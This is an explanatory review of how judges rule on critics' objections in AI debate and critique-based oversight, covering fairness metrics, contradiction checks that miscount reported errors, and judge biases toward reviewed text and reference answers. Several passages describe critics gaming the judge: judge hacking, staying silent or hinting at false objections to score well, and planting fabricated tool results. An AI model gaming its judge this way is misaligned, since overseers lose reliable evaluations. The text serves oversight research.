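# Judging Adversarial Critiques Fairly in AI Debate and Critique-Based Oversight

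## What are the critic and the judge doing, and what would a fair verdict be?

Critique-based oversight checks an AI system's work by having another system look for faults in it. A proposer, usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers, essays or computer code), gives an answer. A critic, often a second copy of the same model, points out what is wrong with it. A judge, either a person or a model, considers both and decides whether the answer stands. Sometimes the judge can also check a source, such as the article the proposer was summarising. Research papers also call the proposer the generator, prover or Alice, and the judge the verifier, but the roles are much the same.

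Suppose somebody asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the proposer writes one. The critic objects that the program gives a wrong result whenever the list has an even number of entries. The judge can then settle the objection by trying the program on a list of four numbers, without having to understand the whole program.

This matters most when the judge knows less than the models. Developers train models partly on evaluations of their output by people or other models, and those evaluations become unreliable when the output is too advanced for the evaluator to assess. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person trying to evaluate a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They suggest rewarding two copies of a model for pointing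 out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge, so that subtle flaws are explained to the judge. The general problem of supervising a system stronger than its supervisor is called scalable oversight.

A critic who points to a specific flaw can make it much easier for a judge to find. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If it does, checking one of its J requirements at random exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single violation, the chance is 1 in 200. But if a critic says that a certain speaker is due in two rooms at ten o'clock, one lookup will either confirm the conflict or expose the claim as false. Problems arise when the judge has no such lookup, or has one and doesn't use it, and instead relies on how convincing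 the objection sounds or whether it matches the text at hand.

Researchers often measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy. In debate, two parties argue against each other before a judge, who decides which answer or claim is right. They may defend opposite answers, as in the original proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, or one may propose an answer and the other review it. In consultancy, a single party argues to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as the comparison for debate, and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

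That coin toss affects how much it means when debate beats consultancy. Michael and colleagues wanted it to represent a worst case, in which a model is trained on the opinions of people who cannot tell true answers from false ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think it probably makes consultancy easy to beat, and they also use an open version, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, similarly loosen the roles in debate by letting the critic agree with the proposer, which makes it more of a second checker than an advocate.

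### Four outcomes, two of them unfair

An objection is one specific claim by the critic that something is wrong. It is valid if the fault is real and false otherwise. The judge can uphold or dismiss both valid and false objections.

| | Judge upholds it | Judge dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid objection** | Fair: a real fault comes to light | Unfair: the fault stays in |
| **False objection** | Unfair: sound work loses | Fair: sound work stands |

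A judge can be unfair by dismissing a valid objection or by upholding a false one. It is easy to avoid only the first error by upholding every objection, or only the second by dismissing every objection. Avoiding both is hard and requires a verdict that depends on whether the fault is real. A judge can wrongly dismiss a valid objection because it contradicts the text at hand, or uphold a false one because it is confident or well put.

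Ruling on an objection also differs from ruling on the answer. Suppose the median program handles even-length lists correctly but fails on lists with repeated numbers. A critic who objects that it fails on even-length lists is wrong, although the program is broken, and a judge who upholds the objection reaches the right conclusion about the program for a bad reason. Sometimes the objection is true and the answer is still correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge rules on whether the proposer's final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. Under that rule, a critic who finds a real slip in the working behind a correct answer ought to lose. When reading any result, it helps to know whether the judge was ruling on the objection or the answer.

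### When the source itself is wrong

A statement is faithful if it agrees with a given source, even a false one, and factual if it agrees with the facts, even those missing from the source. The two are easy to confuse because they usually go together. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary in which the regulator rejected it. The summary is also false, because the article is right.

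Now suppose a brochure misprints the opening date of the Eiffel Tower as 1899 instead of 1889. The proposer summarises the brochure and writes 1899, and the critic objects that the tower opened in 1889. The critic's date is true, though it contradicts the brochure, which the proposer reported faithfully. If the user wanted to know what is in the brochure, the summary stands. If they wanted to know when the tower opened, the critic is right, and a judge who dismisses the objection because the brochure has a different date has made the first kind of unfair ruling.

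Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the distinction into symbols. Write R for the reference (the source), c for a single claim in an answer, R ⊨ c for "R supports c" and R ⊨ ¬c for "R contradicts c". Then:

- An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- An answer fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or any specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

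The two tests differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. If the reference answer is just "1889", the reply "1889, for a world's fair in Paris" fails the first test because the reference doesn't mention the fair, but passes the second because the fair took place. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents.

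Their second test still fails any claim that contradicts the reference R, even when R is mistaken. If R is the misprinted brochure, the critic's true date fails both tests. The definition protects true additions to a source but not true corrections of it, which a critic may need to make. A judge meant to rule on the facts therefore needs a way to find out that the source is wrong, or at least permission to say that the source does not settle the matter.

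### What hangs on the verdict

Some verdicts settle a matter immediately, as when a person accepts or rejects an answer, or an engineer merges code or sends it back. Others become rewards, the scores that training adjusts a model to increase. In the mathematics setup of Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

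The same mistake can cost more in one use than in the other. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer that OpenAI built for working programmers. They want it to raise the findings that maximise this sum:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, an unreported bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes ten more. The comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%. If a false alarm wastes an extra hour instead of ten minutes, the threshold rises to 54%. Programmers who meet too many false alarms stop using the tool, so Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer bad comments. For checks used as training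 rewards, however, they prefer to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept some oversensitivity.

Elasky and colleagues prefer this because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That seems correct for the proposer, but less clearly so when the critic learns from the same verdicts. Upholding a false objection then rewards the critic for making it and encourages more of them. The critic may take up judge hacking, which is learning to win the judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right.

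### Putting a number on fairness

To measure a judge, researchers use questions with known answers and treat the judge as a classifier that sorts the proposer's answers into right and wrong. Four counts describe its record:

- true positives (TP): right answers that the judge accepts
- false positives (FP): wrong answers that the judge accepts
- true negatives (TN): wrong answers that the judge rejects
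- false negatives (FN): right answers that the judge rejects

Over-endorsement, a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers, shows up as false positives. The usual scores combine the four counts in different ways:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- F1 on right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 on wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

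F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It ranges from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), and a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.

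An invented example shows how the scores behave. A proposer gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The critic objects to 30 answers, claiming only that each is wrong. Of those 30 answers, 16 are wrong, so 16 objections are valid and 14 are false. All three judges in the example accept any answer the critic doesn't object to. The first judge also accepts every other answer, the second upholds every objection, and the third checks the objections, upholding 14 of the valid ones and 3 of the false ones.

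| Judge | TP | FP | TN | FN | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Always believes the critic | 66 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 82% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Checks | 77 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 91% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

For the judge who believes the critic, F1 is 132/150 = 0.88 on right answers and 32/50 = 0.64 on wrong ones, for an average of 0.76. MCC is (66 × 16 − 4 × 14) / √(70 × 80 × 20 × 30), or 1000/1833, about 0.55. For the judge who always accepts, the MCC formula gives zero divided by zero. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replace the zero counts with a tiny number and let it shrink. MCC then approaches 0, which is why it is set to 0 by convention in this case.

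The first two judges behave very differently, but their accuracy differs by only two points. Switching from one to the other corrects 16 verdicts and makes 14 others wrong, and accuracy reflects only the net change. Accuracy also depends on how many answers happen to be right. The judge who ignores the critic scores 80% because 80 of the answers are right, and would have scored 95% if 95 had been. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 because class balance varies between their tasks and accuracy would favour a judge that falls back on one verdict.

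F1 on right answers alone would be even worse. It gives 0.89 to the judge who always accepts and 0.88 to the one who believes the critic, because the formula leaves out the wrong answers that a judge correctly rejects. Macro-F1 fixes this by averaging in the F1 on wrong answers. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that guessing can score up to 0.5 when there are two classes, so 0.44 is a poor score. Two different formulas are called macro-F1, and *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends the one used here because the other can give a heavily biased classifier too high a score.

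Macro-F1 and MCC don't show whether a judge is unfair by dismissing valid objections or by upholding false ones. A timid fourth judge might uphold 11 of the 16 valid objections and none of the false ones. Its accuracy would be 91%, its macro-F1 0.83 and its MCC 0.70, almost the same as for the judge who checks. Counting the two unfair outcomes separately shows the difference. The timid judge dismisses five valid objections (31%) and upholds no false ones, while the judge who checks dismisses two valid objections (13%) and upholds 21% of the false ones. Some of the error comes from the critic, which never objected to four of the wrong answers, so even a judge who ruled correctly on all 30 objections would reach only 96% accuracy.

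## Can a check against the source count honest disagreement as an error?

A check against the source can count honest disagreement as an error, and in one experiment this mistake was large enough to overturn the conclusion. The usual tool is a contradiction check, in which a judge receives a list of reference facts and a text, and flags every statement in the text that contradicts a fact. Researchers use such checks to measure hallucination, where a model states things that are false or that its source doesn't support.

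*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) describes a current version of the check against a source. A judge model, Google's gemma-4-31B-it, splits the explanation behind a medical answer into single-fact claims. It compares each claim with the case, the answer options and a human-written explanation, and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If that material doesn't settle a claim, the judge searches a collection of 346,691 medical passages for evidence.

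This check works well enough for a single writer, who seldom mentions a falsehood without also asserting it. But a critic has to mention falsehoods to object to them. Suppose a team of models is planning a trip to Barcelona and one of them books Lisbon. The critic writes that "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". Lisbon is incompatible with the reference fact, so a judge following its instructions flags the sentence and gives the critic the same mark as the agent that made the mistake. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, gives this example and measures how much the confusion mattered in one set of experiments.

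### Asserting a claim and reporting it

Writers present asserted claims as true and report attributed claims as somebody else's. Linguists were marking this difference in text long before anyone used language models as judges. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, introduced FactBank, which contains 208 news documents and 8,837 events. Annotators recorded how certain each event is according to each relevant source, including the writer. In one example, the newspaper Izvestiya said that the leaders of the G-7 countries pretended everything was fine with Russia's economy. The leaders present the healthy economy as a fact, Izvestiya presents it as false, and the writer of the sentence commits to neither view, but a contradiction check can return only one verdict.

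People can make these distinctions fairly reliably. FactBank's annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on the certainty values, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But the wording of a sentence doesn't always determine what its writer is committed to. For *The CommitmentBank*, de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser (2019) collected 1,200 short passages and asked at least eight readers of each how certain the speaker was of a particular clause, from +3 (certainly true) to −3 (certainly false). One passage ends "I didn't know she had a sense of humor." The speaker never asserts that the girl has a sense of humour but clearly takes it to be true.

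In the same way, a critic who writes that the planner "doesn't realise the trip is to Lisbon" is committed to the claim that the trip is to Lisbon, even though the sentence looks like a report about the planner. Linguists have traditionally sorted verbs into those that presuppose that what follows is true, such as "know", and those that don't, such as "think". De Marneffe and colleagues argue that this classification is a very poor predictor of what speakers are committed to, so a judge can't rely on a list of reporting verbs.

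Older language models often failed to distinguish repeating a claim from making it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies that rebut misinformation, which usually have to repeat the false claim. GPT-4 mistook 23% of these rebuttals for assertions of the claim, and it flagged 10% of the rebuttals when asked to detect misinformation. Across rebuttals of misinformation and hate speech, it wrongly flagged 16% of those it had misread in this way and 5% of those it had read correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

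In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) tested models on FactBank. The best had an F1 of 78.9% for the commitments of a text's author but only 25.3% for those of people the author quoted. The second figure probably exaggerates the difficulty for a judge. To score at all, a model had to find the event, name the right source and choose the right label. Only 53 of the 326 errors they counted in the best model were wrong labels. A judge with a short list of known facts has an easier task.

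### One experiment, scored twice

Rodrigues ran teams of three models that planned a holiday for two people. A planner wrote the itinerary, a booking agent arranged flights and hotels, and an advisor covered weather and restaurants. The six reference facts were the destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and length of the trip. Rodrigues deliberately gave the booking agent the wrong city and airport and told it to include them in every update. Rodrigues also gave the advisor the weather for the wrong month and left some of the trip out of part of the planner's briefing.

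In some trials the agents exchanged no messages. In others, which Rodrigues calls full broadcast, each agent's whole output went to the other two, and pairs of agents also compared notes. The original judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, read eight outputs from each trial and listed the facts that each output contradicted, counting any incompatible statement as a contradiction. With agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the average share of facts flagged was 0.289 without messages (25 trials) and 0.554 with full broadcast (10 trials).

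Rodrigues took this to mean that broadcasting carried one agent's error into its teammates' work. A June 2026 preprint had made the same claim from earlier runs, in which the rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658. Rodrigues has since withdrawn the claim. The earlier runs saved only the judge's summaries, so nobody can score them again, but the later runs saved the outputs.

Reading some of those outputs suggested that the agents were mostly reporting the wrong city, not adopting it. In October 2026 Rodrigues therefore had three judge models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, label all 1,832 saved outputs. These included outputs from teams running on Llama 3.3 70B, from teams planning software projects and from teams that exchanged only summaries. For each of the six facts, a judge chose one of four labels:

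- **asserted wrong:** the output states or plans on a value that is incompatible with the fact
- **attributed:** an incompatible value appears only as what another agent or record says, or as one side of an open conflict
- **asserted correct:** the output addresses the fact and gives only compatible values
- **absent:** the output doesn't address the fact

Where several labels fit, the judge had to use the one nearest the top of this list. An output that planned on Lisbon anywhere therefore counted as asserted wrong, even if it named Barcelona elsewhere. Rodrigues used whichever label at least two of the three judges had chosen. For the Haiku teams planning holidays, the rates were:

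| Share of facts | No messages | Broadcast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted wrong | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.0208 |
| Attributed | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.2204 |
| Mentioned (either of these) | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.1996 |

The 95% confidence interval for the asserted difference runs from −0.0458 to +0.0041, so the data are compatible with no change or a small fall, but not with a rise near the original 0.265. Rodrigues had fixed the analysis plan before calling the judges and expected a rise of 0.07 or 0.08. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value as an error, as gpt-4o-mini had done, the new judges found most of the original rise. The two results therefore differ mainly because the question changed, and better judges would have given much the same answer to the old question.

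With broadcasting, the judges labelled 50 outputs from planners and advisors that had been exposed to the wrong destination. The majority label was "attributed" for 49 of them and "asserted correct" for the other. The booking agent asserted the wrong destination in 96% of its outputs when it worked without messages. When it could read its teammates' work, it asserted the wrong destination in 80% of its outputs and reported the conflict in the other 20%.

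### How quotation turns into an error rate

The accounting behind these results is simple. Take a trial with m facts and n judged outputs, which gives m × n labels. Then:

- asserted rate H_A = (number of "asserted wrong" labels) / (m × n)
- attributed rate H_T = (number of "attributed" labels) / (m × n)
- mention rate H_M = H_A + H_T

The rates add up because every fact in every output gets exactly one label. A contradiction check estimates H_M. If we compare two ways of running a team, the changes add up too:

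ΔH_M = ΔH_A + ΔH_T

When the aim is to measure what agents assert, ΔH_T is bias. It is zero only if agents quote wrong values equally often under both arrangements, but broadcasting gives them far more to quote.

Rodrigues also works out how large the effect can get. Suppose one agent holds a wrong value that affects c of the m facts, and that its teammates never mention a wrong value for those facts unless they receive its messages. Let w be the share of judged outputs that this agent writes, and e the chance that a teammate's output is exposed to the wrong value. An exposed output asserts the wrong value with probability α and merely attributes it with probability β. If these chances are the same for every teammate and affected fact, the teammates add:

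- ΔH_A = (c/m) × (1 − w) × e × α
- ΔH_T = (c/m) × (1 − w) × e × β

An output can't receive both labels for the same fact, so α + β is at most 1. Since e is also at most 1, the two contributions together can't exceed c(1 − w)/m. In the holiday task, the wrong city affects two of the six facts (destination and airport), and the booking agent writes three of the eight judged outputs, so the limit is 2/6 × 5/8, or about 0.208. The measured contribution from attributed values was 0.204, so the planners and advisors quoted the wrong city and airport almost as often as they could. The judges found no case in which a planner or advisor asserted either.

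A contradiction check depends only on α + β, so it cannot distinguish this result from a team in which nearly everyone has been misled. The problem is inherent for critics, because identifying every error in a proposer's answer raises a critic's mention rate, β, while saying nothing keeps it at zero. Rodrigues points out that such a score would favour an agent that silently replaced the wrong value over one that reported the conflict. If developers used the score as a training reward, they would reward critics for staying silent.

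### How far the result holds

The evidence that quotation rose sharply is stronger than the evidence that asserted errors did not rise. The original data included only ten Haiku trials with broadcasting, too few to rule out a small effect. With Llama agents, the difference in asserted errors was again close to zero (+0.002), but 2 of 40 exposed outputs asserted the wrong destination.

Some labels were also debatable. One planner's summary read "Destination: Lisbon, Portugal (per Booking Agent)", which a strict reader might call adopting the error. In an earlier reading of the 50 exposed outputs, six seemed to go beyond reporting the error. Counting all six as asserting both the wrong city and the wrong airport moves the asserted difference to +0.004, which is still indistinguishable from zero.

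In November 2026 Rodrigues ran another 40 trials with broadcasting and 40 without, using Haiku agents and two Claude models as judges. Broadcasting lowered the asserted rate by 0.051 if both judges had to agree that a value was asserted, but raised it by 0.016 if one judge was enough. Both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the effect depends on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. The mention rate rose under both rules, by 0.056 and 0.154.

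The original instructions told agents to flag discrepancies, which might explain why they quoted each other so much. In the new trials, Rodrigues also removed three of these requests. Broadcasting still raised the mention rate, and by more than before (0.116 compared with 0.056, with both judges required to agree).

Wording also made some difference. The same two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabelled the original outputs under six versions of the prompt and its input. Of the twelve combinations of judge and version, only one showed a rise in asserted errors for the Haiku holiday teams (+0.025). Two of the other eleven are weak evidence, because many of Sonnet's replies hit a length limit before it finished labelling.

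The split was clearer with stronger agents. In 16 trials without broadcasting and 16 with it, teams running on Claude Opus 5.5 had an asserted rate of 0.156 without broadcasting and 0.018 with it, while the mention rate rose from 0.345 to 0.573. A contradiction check would have shown errors rising by two thirds, although asserted errors fell by almost nine tenths. Opus 5.5 was also the judge for these figures, but the changes were in the same directions with Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge.

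The main weakness is that no human has checked the judges' labels. Rodrigues set aside 120 outputs for this, but the human labels are still pending. The three original judges agreed with each other well (a kappa of 0.763 for whether a value was asserted), but models can share a mistake. Rodrigues did confirm that the asserted rate can change, as it rose from 0.005 in teams with no planted errors to 0.125 in teams with them. But 97% of that increase came from the booking agent, whose instructions required it to state the wrong values, so the comparison doesn't show that the judges would notice a teammate quietly adopting a wrong value. All the trials also come from one experimental set-up with 13 invented scenarios, so the size of the distortion may be quite different elsewhere.

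Rodrigues recommends labelling assertions and attributions separately, treating only the asserted rate as hallucination and reporting the attributed rate beside it. Studies should also include a comparison in which agents are known to assert wrong values. They should use judges from companies other than the agents' developers, show each judge's results separately, and have people check a sample. The four-label prompt takes one call per output, the same as a contradiction check, and the October re-score cost $2.71 in total.

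### A critic who contradicts the source and is right

Separating assertion from attribution protects a critic who reports a conflict. It does nothing for one who correctly contradicts the source, like the critic of the misprinted Eiffel Tower brochure. Suppose the travellers have changed their minds and really are going to Lisbon, but nobody has updated the reference facts. Under Rodrigues's definitions, three possible sentences would fare as follows:

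| The critic writes | Contradiction check | Four-label judge |
|---|---|---|
| "The trip is to Barcelona." | Not flagged | Asserted correct |
| "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona." | Flagged | Attributed |
| "The travellers switched to Lisbon, so the task is out of date." | Flagged | Asserted wrong |

The last sentence is the most useful of the three but gets the worst label, and the first gets the best label even though it is false. FactBank's labels wouldn't help either, because they record who is committed to a claim, not who is right.

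The check can also miss false objections. If a critic writes "some records give Lisbon" without asserting Lisbon itself, the judge may label the sentence attributed, which leaves the asserted rate unchanged even if no such record exists. A critic rewarded on that rate alone could learn to hint at false objections instead of stating them, which is a good reason to track the attributed rate too.

To rule for the critic who is right about Lisbon, the judge needs evidence from outside the source, such as the travellers' email or a newer booking. Even then, judges might not overrule a reference they have been given. The clinical study has such outside evidence in its medical passages, but it uses them only for claims that the case material leaves open. If a model correctly contradicts a mistaken explanation, the claim counts as contradicted, and the judge doesn't check it against the passages.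 Checking contradicted claims against them too would give a correct critic a chance to win.

### Do finer categories help?

Some schemes sort claims more finely by how they relate to the evidence. In *GSAR*, Kamelhar (2026) proposes one for teams of models that investigate computer failures. The judge sorts the claims in a report into four groups. Grounded claims have support in the evidence, ungrounded claims have none, and contradicted claims conflict with it. Complementary claims offer another valid perspective without conflicting with the others. For example, one claim might link a slowdown to an overloaded processor and another to a simultaneous network fault.

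Each claim carries a weight between 0 and 1 for the kind of evidence behind it. Direct output from a tool, such as a database query, weighs close to 1, and a model's own inference weighs less. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

The penalty ρ lies between 0 and 1, and Kamelhar's reference setting is 0.5. A report that scores at least 0.80 passes. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary. If it is below 0.65, the system revises its plan and gathers more evidence.

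Suppose a critic makes four claims of weight 1, of which three are grounded and one correctly contradicts a mistaken record. The critic scores 3/(3 + 0.5), or 0.86, but would have scored 1 by leaving out the correction. A critic whose only claim was the correction would score 0. Counting the correction as complementary would raise the first critic's score to 1, but Kamelhar's definition excludes claims that conflict with grounded ones. Oddly, replacing the correction with an ungrounded claim would lower the score to 0.75, so with ρ at 0.5 the formula penalizes unsupported claims more than claims the evidence contradicts.

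That zero might help because it sends the system back for more evidence, which a plain contradiction check doesn't do, and the new evidence could show that the record is wrong. GSAR also helps a critic who has already obtained a tool result, because the judge can treat the correction as grounded and give it a high weight. But the evidence now conflicts, and the score has no term for conflicting evidence. Kamelhar considered Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining such evidence, but decided against the full version because it would take too much computation and the tool results in one investigation aren't independent. The scheme also doesn't defend against planted evidence. A fabricated tool result would get a high weight, so a dishonest critic who could insert one would benefit too.

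In practice, the categories also depend heavily on the judge. Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. On 200 claims, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4 as judge, GSAR labeled 24% of the claims that Wikipedia refutes as contradicted. RAGAS, which scores how much of an answer its evidence supports, caught 63% with the same judge. With Claude Opus 4.7 as judge, GSAR caught only 6%, and Kamelhar notes that Opus tended to call ambiguous claims complementary. In a later run on 1,000 claims, GSAR with Opus caught 37%. A judge this lenient might avoid marking a correct critic wrong, but it would give the same credit to a false objection.

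Kamelhar had no human grades to compare the scores with, so used Opus 4.7 as an independent grader. On 50 single claims, GSAR's scores rose with the grader's (a rank correlation of 0.53). On 50 summaries written to include unsupported and overconfident claims, the correlation was −0.24, with an interval from −0.49 to +0.02. Critiques probably resemble those summaries more than single claims, because they mix sound and doubtful points.

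## Do judges side with the text they are given?

Judges usually side with the text they are given, but they often have several texts that disagree. When a critic corrects the brochure that misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening date, the judge may have the critic's objection, the brochure, an answer key, and whatever the judge model learned about Paris in training. Agreement could then mean any of four things:

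- accepting the text under review, whatever it claims
- following a reference answer that somebody has supplied as the correct one
- following a source passage, such as the brochure
- following the judge's own beliefs, meaning the answer the model would give to the question itself

A judge that accepts the text under review favors the critic when grading the objection and the proposer when grading the answer. If the judge follows the brochure, the critic loses in both cases. The critic wins when the judge relies on its own beliefs, provided they include the correct opening date for the tower.

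### Accepting whatever is under review

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence that judges accept too much. The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote comments telling the students what was wrong and how to fix it, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts checked nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found 453 invalid ones, which either gave wrong advice or described code that wasn't in the program.

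Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The comments are mostly objections to a student's work, so these judges upheld most of the false objections they saw.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias when judges reviewed answers. Eleven judges graded answers that three weaker models had given in 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice exams and creative writing. On average, the share of answers each judge accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Judges therefore seem to favour whichever text they are reviewing, whether a critic or a proposer wrote it.

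What the judge is told about the author may also influence it. Jain and colleagues presented the comments as a teaching assistant's, which might have lent them authority, although the instructions warned that some could be invalid. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested such labels directly by attaching invented ones to pairs of answers. When they swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" on factual answers, GPT-4o's preferences shifted by 30 percentage points towards the answer marked as newer, but its explanations never mentioned the dates.

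Only about 8% of the comments in the Singapore data were invalid, so a judge who accepted every comment would have an overall accuracy of about 92% while catching none of the invalid ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%), but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%).

Combining the judges' votes helped a little. A simple majority of the fourteen caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, so Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, in which four votes were enough to reject a comment. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones. At those rates, it would remove about 140 invalid comments and 250 valid ones from the whole set, so a vetoed comment would be more likely to be valid than invalid. About a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

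The veto was better at its intended purpose, estimating what share of each model's comments were valid. Its largest error for any of the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single judge. The estimates were close partly because the veto's two kinds of mistake roughly offset each other. It kept about 310 invalid comments and removed 250 valid ones.

Jain and colleagues' other remedy corrects the estimate mathematically. Let g be the share of a model's comments that are valid, v⁺ the share of valid comments that a judge accepts, and v⁻ the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The judge then accepts this share of all the comments:

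P = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Anyone who knows v⁺ and v⁻ from human-checked examples can solve for g:

g = (P + v⁻ − 1) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1)

If v⁺ is 0.96, v⁻ is 0.25 and the judge accepts 94.4% of the comments (P), then g is 0.194/0.21, or about 92%. Because the denominator is small, an error of one point in P becomes an error of nearly five points in g, which makes an estimate from a single judge unreliable. Jain and colleagues instead fitted the values for all fourteen judges and all fourteen comment-writing models together. With human labels for five of the models, their average largest error on the remaining one was 1.2 points, compared with 15.8 points with no human labels.

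This correction is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't help a proposer facing a false objection, because it estimates how many accepted comments are invalid without identifying which ones.

### Following a reference answer

A judge can also side with an answer key, and a correct key helps a great deal. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), analysts with finance degrees graded 1,200 responses from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Five of the models then graded the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer, or with a correct answer that a person had written or checked. The table shows how well GPT-4o's choices between two responses matched the analysts' grades, measured by kappa.

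| Questions that GPT-4o itself | No reference | Its own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| answered incorrectly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The human reference made the biggest difference on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help on those questions and may have hurt, although the two low figures are too uncertain to rank. A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When judges graded one response at a time, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own answers.

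Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to reach false conclusions in the same style, and judges then rejected correct responses at a very high rate. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the false one. Kappa did not fall with a reference from an unrelated question (0.50), so the drop seems to come from the relevant but false content. In some cases a judge identified the mistake and overruled the reference.

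Real tests also contain wrong reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, a popular test of chat models. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found 15 incorrect or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. If a proposer answered 0, a critic who objected would be right, but the judge's reference answer would also be 0.

Even a correct reference can mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in machine-written news summaries. Human annotators had already marked which of the 632 sentences contained errors. The judge saw each summary alone, with the original article, with a correct human-written summary, or with both.

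| The judge also saw | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge the article stopped it from wrongly flagging most of the correct sentences, but adding the reference summary brought most of those errors back. Kumar and colleagues think this happened because two good summaries of an article can include different details. A correct sentence about something the reference leaves out then looks unsupported, even though the article supports it. They also suggest that judges rely on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this.

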